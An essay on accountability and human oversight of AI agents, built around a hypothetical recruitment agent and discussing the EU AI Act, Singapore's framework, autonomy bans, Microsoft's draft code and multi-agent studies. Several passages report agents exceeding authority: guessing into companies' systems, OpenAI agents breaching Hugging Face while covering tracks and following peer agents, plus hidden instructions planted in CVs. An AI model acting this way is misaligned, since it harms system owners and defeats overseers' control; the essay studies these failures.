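The word "strict" is controversial. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and nobody has that opportunity when a harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that people also have an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm. Writing and revising an agenda is such a precaution. The reply seems sound, but it makes the duty modest, because someone who took every reasonable precaution can only describe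 those precautions. That description would tell a rejected applicant something useful, but it would not get her an interview, and Baum and colleagues leave compensation as a separate question.

They also distinguish four ways in which the cycle can fail. The table applies them to the recruitment agent.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Recruitment example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda leaves out or misstates something important | The employer forgets to mention career breaks | Employer |
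| Translation | The system cannot put the agenda into a form the agent can follow | The software turns "an unfamiliar qualification is not a missing one" into a fixed list of accepted diplomas | Software company |
| Compliance | The agent does not follow the agenda while working | The agent sends rejections it should have held | Software company |
| Inspection | Nobody properly compares the results with the agenda | The staff skip the monthly review, or the logs are unreadable | Employer for the skipped review, software company for the logs |

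Baum and colleagues reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed quantity to divide up, so both companies may have to answer for the same harm, each in full. Placing the employer in the table goes beyond what they claim, because their account covers only one person who supervises one or more agents. They say it needs further work before it can cover institutions, shared oversight or agents that negotiate jointly. The recruitment agent has an institution in charge and three overseers. To fit the theory, the employer would at least have to name one person, perhaps the personnel director, as the owner of the agenda.

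### Objections to governing in advance

Baum and colleagues concede that an agenda, with its supporting documents, inspection records and revision histories, can make an organisation look in control whether or not it is. They admit that their framework can't prevent this pretence, but argue that it makes the pretence easier to recognise, because a real agenda contains reasons instead of boxes to tick, a real inspection looks at patterns, and the person in charge remains answerable however tidy the paperwork. This helps only if someone outside the company can examine the records, and a rejected applicant will probably never see the agenda. A regulator could start by asking what the inspections had changed. The inspections were probably for show if the agenda is still in its first version after an agent has processed 480,000 applications in a year.

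Moral luck raises a more philosophical difficulty. Suppose two employers write the same agenda with equal care, but only one receives hundreds of applications with a diploma that the agent misreads. Baum and colleagues accept that luck still matters, because it now determines whether the agenda anticipated the cases that came up. They deny that bad luck becomes fault, because both employers were answerable all along and the unlucky one may have a good excuse. This is a fair account of blame, but in practice only the unlucky employer will be called on to answer.

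The difficulty of new cases seems more serious to me than either of these in practice.

Because no agenda can anticipate everything, Baum and colleagues rely on triggers that stop the agent when a case is novel or uncertain, and on revision afterwards. The triggers work if the agent recognises the case as new, but a model may misread a diploma with complete confidence, and then a trigger based on uncertainty will not fire. Baum and colleagues cite research by Kilov and colleagues in which language models handled neatly packaged moral dilemmas well but struggled to pick out the morally relevant features of noisy material, and a pile of CVs is noisy. A simple count of rejections is safer because it does not depend on the agent's judgement, but it catches only the patterns that somebody thought to count. When something new goes wrong, the first few applicants are harmed before the employer learns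 how to prevent it.

The agent may also fail to follow the agenda. Baum and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Shapira and colleagues attacked live agents to find their weaknesses and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions. Ordinary software can enforce some parts of the agenda. It can stop the agent from withdrawing offers by denying it access to that function, and it can count rejections without relying on the model. But no access control can make the agent weigh a career break fairly. The agenda is therefore more dependable where it resembles an ordinary list of permissions than in the part about values, which is what the theory adds.

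Baum and colleagues conclude from this that if high-risk agents need anticipatory oversight and cannot yet have it, organisations should defer using them. They require the technology to express the agenda as reasons that can outweigh one another, keep records that a person can realistically read against the agenda, and put revisions into effect promptly and reliably. They think the evidence suggests that current systems do not meet these requirements in any demanding sense. If they are right about the evidence, their view would keep the recruitment agent off the market for now, even though it seems to offer companies a way to run agents without constant supervision.

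### Whether an agenda satisfies Article 14

Baum and colleagues argue that their approach is compatible with Article 14 of the AI Act, and they match their three requirements to the abilities listed in paragraph 4. The requirements match the monitoring ability well. An agent's "unexpected performance" is often a pattern across many actions, and readable records help an overseer find it. An agenda written as reasons should also help her interpret what the agent produces.

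The match is much weaker for the abilities to override a particular output and to stop the system. Revising the agenda changes the next rejection but not the current one. In Baum and Laux's scheme, anticipatory oversight shapes the process that produces decisions, but only a person who can step in before an individual decision takes effect can alter it. They add that the law's idea of human oversight requires people to be actually prepared and able to intervene, not merely to hold the right position in the process.

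An agenda alone would therefore probably fail Article 14. An agenda whose triggers hold doubtful rejections for a person to review, combined with a working stop button, has a good chance of passing, but it would meet points (d) and (e) through the held rejections and the button. Baum and colleagues do not really claim more than this, since they present the two kinds of oversight as complements and rely on tripwires and hand-offs for these same points. They also leave open whether an agent that failed their three requirements would breach the article, because "commensurate" oversight depends on the case.

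Article 14 puts its design duties on the provider, but Baum and colleagues expect the deployer to write the agenda, which they think could fall under the deployer's duties in Article 26. They acknowledge a risk that writing one would count as a substantial modification and turn the employer into a provider. The software company could reduce that risk by planning for customers' agendas in its initial assessment and testing the range of settings it lets them choose, since a change the provider planned for is not a substantial modification.

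### Singapore's framework

None of the EU, OECD or UNESCO instruments calls for a normative agenda. The closest official counterpart is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The government launched it on 22 January 2026 as guidance for organisations, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

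Like Baum and colleagues, IMDA starts from the problem that continuous human oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools, data and freedom to plan before deployment, and to prefer software to written instructions to the model for enforcing those limits. Organisations should require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. If an agent attempts something that no approval policy covers, or if its supervisors can't be reached, the system should refuse by default. When monitoring reveals an anomaly, the organisation should reassess the limits.

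This covers most of the practices Baum and colleagues recommend, but less of their theory. IMDA does not ask for a written account of the values an agent should weigh, and its idea of accountability does not include a duty to answer to affected people whether or not anyone is at fault.

The companies in IMDA's case studies give their agents different amounts of freedom. At the data company Terminal 3, the human resources director issues a digital credential before each monthly payroll run that sets which records the payroll agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total payment. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. Dayos, an automation company, sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review them. Its agent resolves the safest 60 per cent alone, subject to an audit every two weeks, and needs an engineer's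 approval for another 30 per cent. It does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

Agents get less freedom in recruitment than in payroll. IMDA lists sending communications among the irreversible actions that may need human approval, and a rejection email would count as one. X0PA, the recruitment software company in the case studies, keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection, so recruiters and hiring managers make the decisions that matter most to applicants.

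## The view that some autonomy should not be granted

X0PA keeps people at two points in its hiring process, but Singapore's framework is voluntary, so a competitor may choose differently. Some people think companies should not always get to make that choice, because human-centric AI rules out certain agents or delegations no matter how good the logs are or how carefully someone has written the agenda.

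### Five levels of autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues against developing agents at the top of a five-level scale of autonomy. The scale ranks programs by how much of their behaviour the language model determines. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

| Level | What the model does | What people still control |
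|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces text that does not affect what the program does next | Everything the program does |
| Router | Chooses between paths that a developer wrote | How each function works |
| Tool call | Chooses a tool and the details to give it | What functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Decides what to do next, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
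| Fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | Nothing |

The recruitment agent is at the fourth level. It decides which subagent to call and when a file is finished, but it can use only the functions the software company gave it. Mitchell and colleagues think nobody should develop agents at the fifth level, which they define as systems "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". They think semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

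### Why risk grows as people cede control

Mitchell and colleagues collected product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports about agents. They identified 14 values at stake, such as privacy and accuracy, and considered how greater autonomy would affect each. Autonomy brings both benefits and risks for some values, including efficiency and equity, but they conclude that the risks to safety, security and privacy grow with it. This is a reasoned judgement, since they did not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm.

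One reason given for withholding some autonomy is that errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has only about a 60 per cent chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake. Someone who checks each output can stop an error before the next step builds on it, but loses that chance if they hand over the whole sequence. Actions that are safe individually can also do harm together, as when the secretary agent forwarded the same manuscript six times.

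Another reason applies specifically to the fifth level. At the first four levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may find a way around such restrictions that nobody anticipated.

Mitchell and colleagues end with a nuclear false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by checking one warning system against another. The computers did not write code or launch anything. They gave bad information, which people checked before acting. The incident therefore supports keeping a person between a warning and an irreversible act more than it supports banning one kind of software.

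The paper finds "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. That claim was easier to make in February 2025 than it would be now, when coding agents that write and run programs are ordinary products. Whether the ban would cover these agents depends on which of the paper's descriptions of full autonomy is used. A coding agent confined to a sealed test environment is fully autonomous by the table's description, but not by the definition in the text, because it stays within constraints that people set. The definition probably better reflects what Mitchell and colleagues meant.

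### What the Pro-Human AI Declaration asks for

A broader demand for limits came in March 2026 with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The declaration's website lists organisations that rarely appear together, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the declaration's 33 principles, so a signature is weak evidence of support for any particular one.

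Some principles prohibit developers outright from designing AI systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. They also prohibit anyone from developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. If it is not obvious that people could control a highly autonomous system, independent overseers should review it before development begins and have authority to prohibit it. This would address Gori's doubt about the AI Act, whose enforcement powers over unreleased models are unclear.

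Other principles concern control of the systems that people do build. Operators must be able to shut down a powerful system promptly, and companies must not use AI as a "liability shield" to avoid responsibility for their own actions. Humans should also choose "how and whether to delegate" decisions. The employer could quote that principle in its defence, because its managers did choose to let the agent reject people. The declaration doesn't specify whose choice counts when one person delegates a decision about another.

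### Microsoft's draft code

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which applies a similar idea to its own models. According to Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, the draft ranks following the code above completing a task, so a model will fail a task if it could succeed only by meaningfully violating the code. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) attributes this to fears that AI may go to dangerous lengths to finish a task.

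Suppose the recruitment agent runs on a Microsoft model and has to confirm 200 security licences by Friday, but is denied access to the licence register. It then finds an administrator's password in an old email that would let it in. Under the code, it should leave the password alone, miss the deadline and report why. Such a rule is meant to prevent roughly what the Gemini model did when it guessed its way into three companies' systems.

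Hennis reports that the draft also requires an agreed stopping condition for autonomous work, after which the model may not continue or restart without renewed authorisation. Models must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, or hide their actions from human auditors. Text in files and on web pages has no authority by default, so an agent should ignore a hidden instruction in a CV to rank the applicant first. Gibson (2026) adds in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that models may not expand their own goals, and that any subagents must work under limits at least as strict and honour shutdown instructions.

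Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the matter was urgent because about 700 OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face in July and at times tried to cover their tracks. He called it "a warning shot".

Microsoft does not yet train models on the code, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code's chain of command places it above the policies of the company that deploys the model, and those policies above users' preferences. Applicants are not included, so a model could follow the code perfectly and stop whenever the employer asked, but still reject people unfairly before it was stopped.

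### Three kinds of limit

These proposals combine three different limits. Lawmakers could ban a level of autonomy, reserve a list of decisions for people, or require that people can revoke every delegation. These limits would affect the recruitment agent very differently.

A ban on the fifth level would barely affect the CV-reading agent. By the table's description, the agent might count as fully autonomous if it wrote a ten-line script to extract text from an unusual file format. Yet it can reject a well-qualified applicant while remaining at the fourth level. Banning the fourth level too would stop those rejections, but it would also stop the agent from scheduling interviews, which is harmless.

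A reserved list names particular decisions that must stay with people. UNESCO's rule against ceding life and death decisions to AI is a very short one. *The Interposition Problem* (Valente, 2026), a personal contribution to a discussion site hosted by the European Commission, proposes a longer list, a "non-delegable core" of actions that no agent may take alone, even if its user consents. It includes irrevocable payments above a threshold the user sets, binding contracts, irreversible medical decisions and important public statements. All of these actions are impossible to undo, and a person shapes who she is in the world through them.

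For the recruitment agent, that list protects the wrong party. A person would have to make a job offer, because it can become a binding contract, but the agent could probably still send a rejection, which doesn't bind the employer to anything. Valente starts from the user's authorship of her own decisions, and the user here is the employer. A list based on harm to affected people, such as UNESCO's recommendation on decisions that are hard to reverse, would instead require a person to make the rejection.

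Since most applications end in rejection, reserving rejections for people would take nearly as many staff as the 21 full-time reviewers needed to approve every application. The employer could avoid most of that work by having the agent rank applicants and a person pick from the top 50. But then nobody reads the lowest-ranked applications, and the person's decision to reject them is little more than a formality. A list of decisions reserved for people therefore also has to define what counts as making a decision.

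Valente warns that too many requests for approval lead people to approve everything unread. In a reply to a reader, however, he adds the creation of subagents to his core, with human approval each time. An agent that created a new subagent for every CV would then send its overseers 40,000 requests a month. Valente argues that creating a subagent has unbounded consequences and is irreversible once the subagent has acted. That fairly describes some subagents, but not one that can only read a single document.

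Requiring revocability would let the agent reject people only while someone continued to authorise it. If its authority lapsed at six on Friday evening, when the staff left, the misread diploma would harm nobody over the weekend, but about 3,500 applications would wait until Monday. This goes further than the stop button in Article 14, which works only if somebody presses it, because the agent would stop unless somebody renewed its authority.

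Revoking an agent's authority doesn't undo what it has already done. Revocation can also become impossible in practice, even if the agent can still be switched off. An employer that has dismissed its recruiters and depends on the agent to handle 40,000 applications may keep it running despite known faults, because nobody is left to take over. A serious test of revocability would have the employer complete a hiring round without the agent. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) applies a related test to the model itself, assessing whether it could undermine control so far that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down.

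### Delegation as an exercise of agency

People also exercise agency when they choose to delegate. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an agent that helps a blind user navigate busy staircases. The user gives up some control over each step and gains the freedom to go where he likes. Similarly, a woman who cares for a sick parent might knowingly let an agent negotiate and sign her household contracts. A rule that stopped her would restrict her agency, even if it was meant to protect it.

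This objection is most damaging to Valente's list, which applies regardless of consent. He answers that authorising an agent is different from being the author of what it does. Someone who tells an agent to "handle my inbox" has not decided to accept a financial commitment it makes in her name. An interface can also make refusal so awkward that she formally approves a decision the agent has effectively made. Both are good reasons to doubt some consent, but neither shows that informed consent is never enough. People already give lawyers power of attorney to sign contracts for them. Valente would need to explain why an agent is different, perhaps because a lawyer can be held responsible for a bad decision and an agent can't.

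The argument supports the employer much less, because the employer chose to delegate but the applicant, whose career the decision affects, did not. Freedom to delegate one's own affairs does not include freedom to decide how much care other people receive. The argument therefore does not defeat a list that reserves decisions about others for humans. It also leaves the case for banning fully autonomous agents mostly intact, to the extent that their risks fall on outsiders, such as people whose data a hijacked agent leaks.

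Letting people revoke an agent's authority is usually compatible with letting them delegate, since it only adds the choice to stop. A narrow exception is people who want to bind themselves. A gambler might tell a financial agent not to release her savings for a year, whatever she says later, and a strict rule that all delegation must be revocable would deny her that protection.

### The alternative may be a worse decision

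Reserving a decision for a person helps only if the person decides well. Mitchell and colleagues concede that mood, hunger, lack of sleep and bias make people inconsistent, and that agents might be more consistent, although agents also absorb bias from human data. A job applicant might reasonably prefer an answer today from a tested agent to one from a tired recruiter in three weeks.

This is a serious problem for a reserved list, which returns those decisions to the recruiter. But consistency can make harm worse. If one of 20 recruiters misunderstands a foreign diploma, an applicant with that diploma has a good chance of reaching one of the other 19. If the agent misunderstands it, the error affects every applicant with that diploma. A list could address both risks by reserving rejections based on unfamiliar qualifications for the recruiter and leaving routine ones, such as those for an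 expired licence, to the agent.

The objection is weak against a ban on the fifth level of autonomy, because the alternative to a fully autonomous agent is usually a less autonomous one rather than a tired human. It is also weak against making an agent's authority revocable, except when that authority lapses and people have to take over the work or let it wait.

### Where to draw the line

Mitchell and colleagues accept that autonomy lies on a sliding scale and that researchers have not agreed on its levels. That makes any ban hard to draft but does not by itself make one unworkable. Speed limits also set a cutoff on a continuous scale, and they work because speed is a reasonably good measure of danger.

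The ability to write code is a weaker sign of danger. An agent that runs its own code in a sealed environment may be harmless, while a fourth-level agent with a bank connection could empty an account using only the functions people gave it. Mitchell and colleagues themselves note that an agent with access to ordinary screens and menus can do much of what a human user can, without setting off any warning. A ban would work better if it targeted what an agent can access, which is close to Gardhouse and colleagues' advice to look at tools and permissions.

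A reserved list has unclear cases too, such as how large a payment must be before a person has to approve it, but a regulator can settle many of them with a number. Revocability is also a matter of degree, since one agent may stop in a second and another in an hour, but it is easier to test. An inspector can withdraw the agent's authority and time how long the last subagent keeps working.

### If others build it anyway

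A developer that refuses to build a highly autonomous agent may lose customers to a competitor that will. This could easily happen under the draft code, which according to Hennis does not cover other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts. A customer who finds a Microsoft model too ready to fail its task could switch to one of those models without leaving Microsoft.

Suleyman proposes that the leading laboratories coordinate. He told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that this would mean disclosing their models' capabilities to third parties. Disclosure would help outsiders notice when someone crossed a line, but it would not oblige anyone to stop.

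Displacement weakens any voluntary limit. Among legal limits, it most weakens a ban on development, because the work can move to a country without one. A reserved list or a duty of revocability can apply where the agent is used. If EU law required a person to decide on rejections, an employer in Lyon would have to provide one whether its agent came from Paris, Seattle or Shenzhen.

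## Who answers for long tasks and chains of delegation

If the law requires a person to decide each rejection, it is clear who answers for it. Without that rule, an agent may pass part of the decision to another company's agent, and the four views differ on whether anyone can then trace the result to a person. Defenders of the existing principles point out that a company runs every agent. Critics reply that the company may be unable to find out what its agent did.

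Both can be right, because the law can set in advance who owes the applicant a response, while who could have prevented the mistake depends on what each company knew and recorded.

### One rejection, traced backwards

Take the applicant whose year of parental leave became a "dismissal". She complains, and the employer's staff work back from the rejection email.

| Step, latest first | Who is behind it | What they knew | What they could have done |
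|---|---|---|---|
| The main agent rejects her | Employer (deployer), software company (provider) | Her file contained a weak reference | The employer could have had such rejections held for a person |
| The reference checker reports a weak reference | Outside firm, probably the provider of a separate system | The former employer's exact words, but not the CV | Passed on the reply instead of a grade |
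| The former employer gives a non-committal reply | Nobody with a role under the AI Act | That she had been on leave | Corrected the mistake, if the request had explained where the "dismissal" came from |
| The main agent asks about a "dismissal" | Software company (provider) | Whether its agents pass on guesses as facts, if it had tested for this | Made the agent quote the CV with every claim |
| The CV reader misreads the leave | Software company, using another company's language model | How well the reader handles career breaks, if it had tested this; the model's maker did not know of this use | Tested the reader on CVs with career breaks |

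Only the applicant and her former employer knew the truth. Nobody asked the applicant, and the former employer has no duties under the Act. The software company had the most chances to prevent the error, but it never saw her file.

It is hard to say who the deployer of the reference checker is. The software company chose it, while the employer benefits from it but may not know it exists. The outside firm, at least, could not escape the Act by moving abroad. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that it also covers foreign systems if their output is used in the EU.

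The applicant can complain without first finding the cause of the error. The GDPR requires the employer to provide a person who can reconsider the decision, and strict moral answerability would also require the employer to explain itself without proof of fault. The best argument for the existing principles is that she has one place to go, however long the chain is. But an employer that cannot find the cause can correct only her case, and the CV reader will go on misreading other people's leave.

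### Instructions and facts that get lost

Long chains can lose instructions as well as facts. Suppose the employer's instruction not to count career breaks against anyone has a 98 per cent chance of surviving each handover, independently of the others. Its chance of surviving *n* handovers is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 94 per cent after three handovers and about 67 per cent after 20. After 35, it is more likely than not to have been lost. If 1,600 applicants a month have career breaks, an agent without the instruction would judge about 94 of their files even with only three handovers. For the instruction to have a 95 per cent chance of surviving 20 handovers, each handover would have to preserve it about 99.7 per cent of the time.

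The assumption that each handover fails independently is probably wrong. Agents that run on the same model are likely to drop the same kinds of instruction, so one instruction might get through every handover and another hardly any. Agents in a long chain can also read the employer's original document instead of relying on the previous agent's version. If all 20 agents do this, and each takes in the instruction 98 per cent of the time, the last agent has it 98 per cent of the time instead of 67. The chance that all 20 have it is still only 67 per cent, which matters if any one of them can do harm alone.

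The 98 per cent is an illustration, and agents have done much worse in a related experiment. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving everybody with a team in which each person had their own agent. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings where several people share something limited: a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The study usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario. Teams did worse in all four settings. With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, against 64 per cent for the single agent.

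The group orders and bookings come closest to a handover. One person makes a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the outcome measured is whether the final order respects it. In 94 to 99 per cent of cases, the request had been sent to the agent that placed the order. But in only 47 to 67 per cent was it in the material that agent was working from, because an agent could place the order before reading its messages. The order respected the request 56 to 68 per cent of the time when it was in that material, and 19 to 36 per cent when it was not.

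These messages were between equals, so the rates don't transfer directly to a main agent instructing a subagent. They still show how ordinary logs can mislead. An investigator who saw only the message log would conclude that the agent knew about the request and ignored it, when quite often the agent had never read it.

In 58 per cent of the Opus 5 team runs and 53 per cent of the Claude Sonnet 5 team runs, an agent also made a claim about a person that its information did not support, much like the "dismissal". Opus 5 judged which claims were unsupported in both sets of runs, including its own, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones.

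Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a simple software check that blocked each order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73 per cent of these reruns succeeded, compared with 46 per cent without the check. Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference.

### Work that nobody checks as a whole

Agents sometimes have the information they need and still don't act. In the clinic scenarios where a patient's details arrived over several calls, teams of Opus 5 agents failed to book some urgent patients in time. For 80 per cent of those patients, at least one agent had all the facts by the end.

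Psychologists call the human version of this diffusion of responsibility, in which people who would step in alone hold back in a group. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether it also happens to agents. They asked a single agent, and a team of one manager and eight coders, to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the experiment measured which goal the agents sacrificed. They ran each model about 30 times in each arrangement.

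With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for the two weaker models. But when the agents built a news recommender that had to trade misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. Stronger models therefore don't always make worse teams, and a company can't predict how a team will behave from how a single agent using the same model behaves.

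On the sepsis task, the coders tended to stay within their own modules. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it once they noticed. Across the models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, which shrank to 4 after a statistical adjustment for those three behaviours. This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility, though such an adjustment cannot prove cause, and the link was much weaker for the recommender.

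Several obvious remedies, including a group chat and peer review among agents, did not work reliably. On the sepsis task, even telling every coder they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety document for everyone. In the adjusted figures, naming a lead seemed to work by getting somebody to test and repair the whole program. The document seemed to make agents more cautious in their own modules.

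A lead also helped in one of the other experiment's settings, the shared computing budget, where teams of four and eight did better than the single agent once a lead ranked everyone's jobs by value. A lead seems to help when nobody is looking after the overall result, but to do little when the problem is an unread message.

The recruitment agent could also have a safety lead, a subagent that compares each proposed rejection with the original CV and can put the rejection on hold. It would probably have detected that the CV mentioned no dismissal. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, so a company using others should check that the remedy works with those models. The safety lead has no duty to explain its decisions, so the employer would still have to name a person who answers for what it lets through.

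### When a score is the decision

When knowledge is split between companies, the company that must explain a decision may not know how it was made. In a blog post, Anita Srinivasan (2026) argues that the liability rules now being written for agents assume a single agent, even though companies already combine specialised agents from different makers.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a simpler version of this, with two companies and no agents, in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (*OQ v Land Hessen*). A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but withheld the rest, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

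SCHUFA's scores were automated, so the dispute over Article 22 of the GDPR was mainly about whether producing a score counts as making a decision. The Court held that it does when the recipient "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The Court reasoned that any other answer would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain it because it generally lacked the information. The rejected applicant would face the same gap if the employer sent her to the outside firm and the firm replied that it only grades references.

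If the main agent rejects almost everyone with a weak reference, the outside firm's grade probably counts as a decision in its own right. The firm would then need a legal exception to produce such grades, and would usually have to let her contest the grade with a person. Much would depend on the employer's own figures, because the CJEU relied on how banks actually used the score, as the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) explains. A high rejection rate is not enough by itself, since most applicants get rejected anyway. A better test compares applicants whose files are otherwise similar. If 60 per cent of those with a good reference get an interview and only 2 per cent of those with a weak one do, the grade largely determines who gets one.

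The judgment does not reach every company in a chain of agents. Both companies in the case were data controllers, meaning that each decided why and how it used the data. An outside firm that only follows the employer's instructions is a processor, and the duties under Article 22 stay with the employer. A main agent may also combine modest contributions from six subagents, none of which is decisive. The employer would still answer for the automated rejection, but the applicant would have no claim under Article 22 against the companies behind the subagents.

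The ruling probably matters most when an employer puts a person at the end of the chain. If a recruiter approves almost every rejection that follows a weak reference, the grade could still be an automated decision, even though the employer may say that a human decided.

### What logs, identities and limits would repair

Shared logs would help with scattered knowledge. Each company in the chain would record its steps under the same case number, including the information each agent had when it acted, so that the employer could trace the word "dismissal" back to the CV reader. The AI Act requires the employer to keep logs only if they are under its control, so it would have to get the rest by contract, preferably in advance.

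An agent identity is a credential that links an agent to the company responsible for it and to whoever authorised the task. If the reference request had included one, the former employer could have asked the responsible company what dismissal the request referred to. Identities are less useful when an agent gets hold of someone else's credentials, because the log then identifies the wrong party.

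Limiting the authority that agents pass on deals with instructions getting lost in handovers. Under such limits, a subagent never gets more authority than the agent above it, and usually gets less, for a limited time. Microsoft's draft code contains a version of this rule. The employer could limit the reference checker to questions about dates and duties, and ordinary software could enforce that limit at every handover. The limit would then hold after 20 handovers just as it would after one, unless the software failed.

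But software cannot enforce the values in an employer's agenda, such as fairness to people with career breaks. For those values, the employer has to rely on a shared document and a check of the finished decision, and both can fail.

### Agents that act for consumers

In recruitment, the employer at the top of the chain can afford lawyers and has duties toward the people below. When a consumer sends an agent to shop for her, she is at the top of the chain. She is not a deployer under the AI Act, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use, so nobody on her side of the chain has the duties that Article 26 gives the employer.

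Christoph Busch's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, published in July 2026 by the European think tank CERRE, examines the position of a consumer whose agent buys things for her. EU consumer law assumes that a human makes the purchase. It requires her to acknowledge explicitly that she is taking on an obligation to pay, and nobody has settled whether an agent can do this for her. The law also protects people from manipulative screen designs, but gives no equivalent protection when hidden instructions on a web page mislead an agent.

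Suppose a consumer's agent switches her to a more expensive energy tariff. The loss could fall on her, on the agent's provider or on the energy company, and according to CERRE the existing rules give little guidance on which. Who bears it might depend on who runs the agent. A merchant that runs one has a reason to make it favour the merchant's own products, and the consumer may have no way of telling.

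Busch wants legislators to settle whether contracts made through agents are valid, and companies to build consent, information and redress into the technical protocols that agents use to trade. He also wants the rules to distinguish an agent that asks the consumer to confirm each step from one that buys on its own. That seems right. Holding whoever delegates responsible for the result is reasonable for an employer, but when a consumer delegates a purchase, it would put the loss on the person consumer law is meant to protect. This is fairly urgent, since by some estimates agents will handle 10 to 20 per cent of online purchases by 2030.

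### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In the best-documented real case, agents exceeded the authority people had given them. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests communicated without permission, gained unauthorized internet access, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) gives OpenAI's account.

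An internal team noticed some of this behaviour in late May. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents caused an outage, but the leaders handling it did not grasp the significance of what the agents had been doing. They had the immediate faults fixed, and testing resumed. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. A security alert at OpenAI set off an investigation on 19 July, and staff connected the two events the next day. The company disclosed its role on 21 July, more than seven weeks after the behaviour was first noticed.

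This case should have been easy to trace, because OpenAI had made the models, was running the tests, and owned the systems where the trouble began. Yet information did not get from one team to another within the company. The recruitment chain is likely to be harder to trace, since it involves at least three companies, each with its own records.

Some agents took goals from one another, and at least one recognised that an action was unauthorised but went ahead after another agent told it to. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that cited its peers' actions to justify continuing. This resembles diffusion of responsibility, although other agents refused to take part. A limit on delegated authority would make such an approval invalid, because the agent that gave it had no authority to pass on.

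OpenAI did answer for the incident, though not always promptly or in person. Fortune (2026) reported that on 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions and said the company was still investigating. Two days later Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he had asked OpenAI for the details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). OpenAI's August report accepted that the incident "should never have occurred". Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation the same day.

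In September, US senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI about the breach of an AI startup (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one of them, Josh Hawley, sent 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after the company detected the behaviour. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking a court order against unauthorised access rather than damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Hawley said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation to a Senate hearing on 30 September (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

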